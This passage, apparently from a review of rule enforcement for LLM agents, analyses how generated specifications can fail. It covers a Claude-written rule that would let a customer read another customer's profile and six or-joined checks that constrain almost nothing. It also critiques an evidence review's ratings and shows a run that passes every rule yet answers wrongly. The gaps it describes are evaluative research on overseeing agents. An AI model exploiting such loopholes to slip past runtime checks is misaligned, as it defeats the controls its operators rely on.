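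| Must the profile belong to that customer? | Yes | No, any profile is accepted |
| Additional checks | None | Six, linking the profile to later changes to orders |

Under Claude's rule as printed, a customer could identify herself correctly and then ask for another customer's profile. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct and attribute the difference to redundant checks in Claude's. Their adversarial tasks, in which customers try to access other people's orders, would be a better test, but they didn't run the generated rules on those tasks.

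The six extra checks do almost nothing. Each requires the agent to read the profile before a certain action, such as cancelling an order. Claude joined them with "or", so satisfying one is enough, and an agent that never cancels anything satisfies the rule about cancellations. An agent could break the combined rule only by performing all six actions in one run before reading the profile. If Claude had joined them with "and", the agent would have needed to read the profile before every change, which the policy doesn't require.

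Matching scores therefore don't show that two sets of rules are equivalent. A solver could test for equivalence by searching for a trace that one set accepts and the other rejects. Here it would find the stolen profile, and a person could then judge which verdict is right without reading either formula. The method needs two versions of the rules, which two models could write independently.

### How certain the evidence is

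Dantas and colleagues rate the field's main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine that grades evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A claim starts at high and loses a level for each serious weakness, such as resting on one study or on a narrow set of tasks. "Very low" means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Seven of their nine claims received this rating, including three that matter here:

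| Claim | Basis | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Translations into temporal logic have valid syntax over 90% of the time | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Translations into PDDL are correct 24.8% to 34.2% of the time | One benchmark | Very low |
| Enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very low |
| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | Sah and colleagues | Very low |

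The ratings are reasonable as warnings against applying a number to a new setting, but the claims differ more than the ratings suggest. Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from a proof. AgentSpec has no such proof, and Kamath and colleagues measured its conformance at 65% to 86% on ordinary tasks. The claim about the safe success rate rests on a small sample, but its more basic problem is that the rate didn't fall in the study cited for it.

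Dantas and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their review. One person selected the studies. When three of them later repeated the search, they found eleven suitable studies that the review had missed. They also agreed that three of the included studies, all on translating plain language into temporal logic, didn't fit the criteria because they don't involve agents. One of these is the source of the 44.4% to 86.1% range. The review also states that no included study measured how enforcement affected the time per task, but the Agent-C study did.

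### The right steps and the wrong answer

A specification may express exactly what its author meant and still not require the answer to be true. In the question about Milhouse, suppose the first search result names the actor who voiced him but not the origin of his name. The agent could then look up "named after", as it did in the original run, but instead it writes a final thought and answers with the actor's name.

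| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The run starts with Question and ends with Answer | Satisfied |
| An action and its input follow every ordinary thought | Satisfied |
| The agent searches at least once before it answers | Satisfied |
| The answer appears in a tool's result | Satisfied |

The run satisfies every rule, but the answer is wrong. The first three rules concern only the order of the steps. The fourth concerns the content, but it requires only that the name occur in the search result, not that Milhouse was named after that person. A developer could require a second search, but the agent could still misread the result.

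A rule can check whether something is true only against a reliable record. The shop's database contains the payment method for each order, so a rule can stop a refund to the wrong card. If a database contained the origin of Milhouse's name, the developer could compare the agent's answer with it, but then the agent would not need to search.
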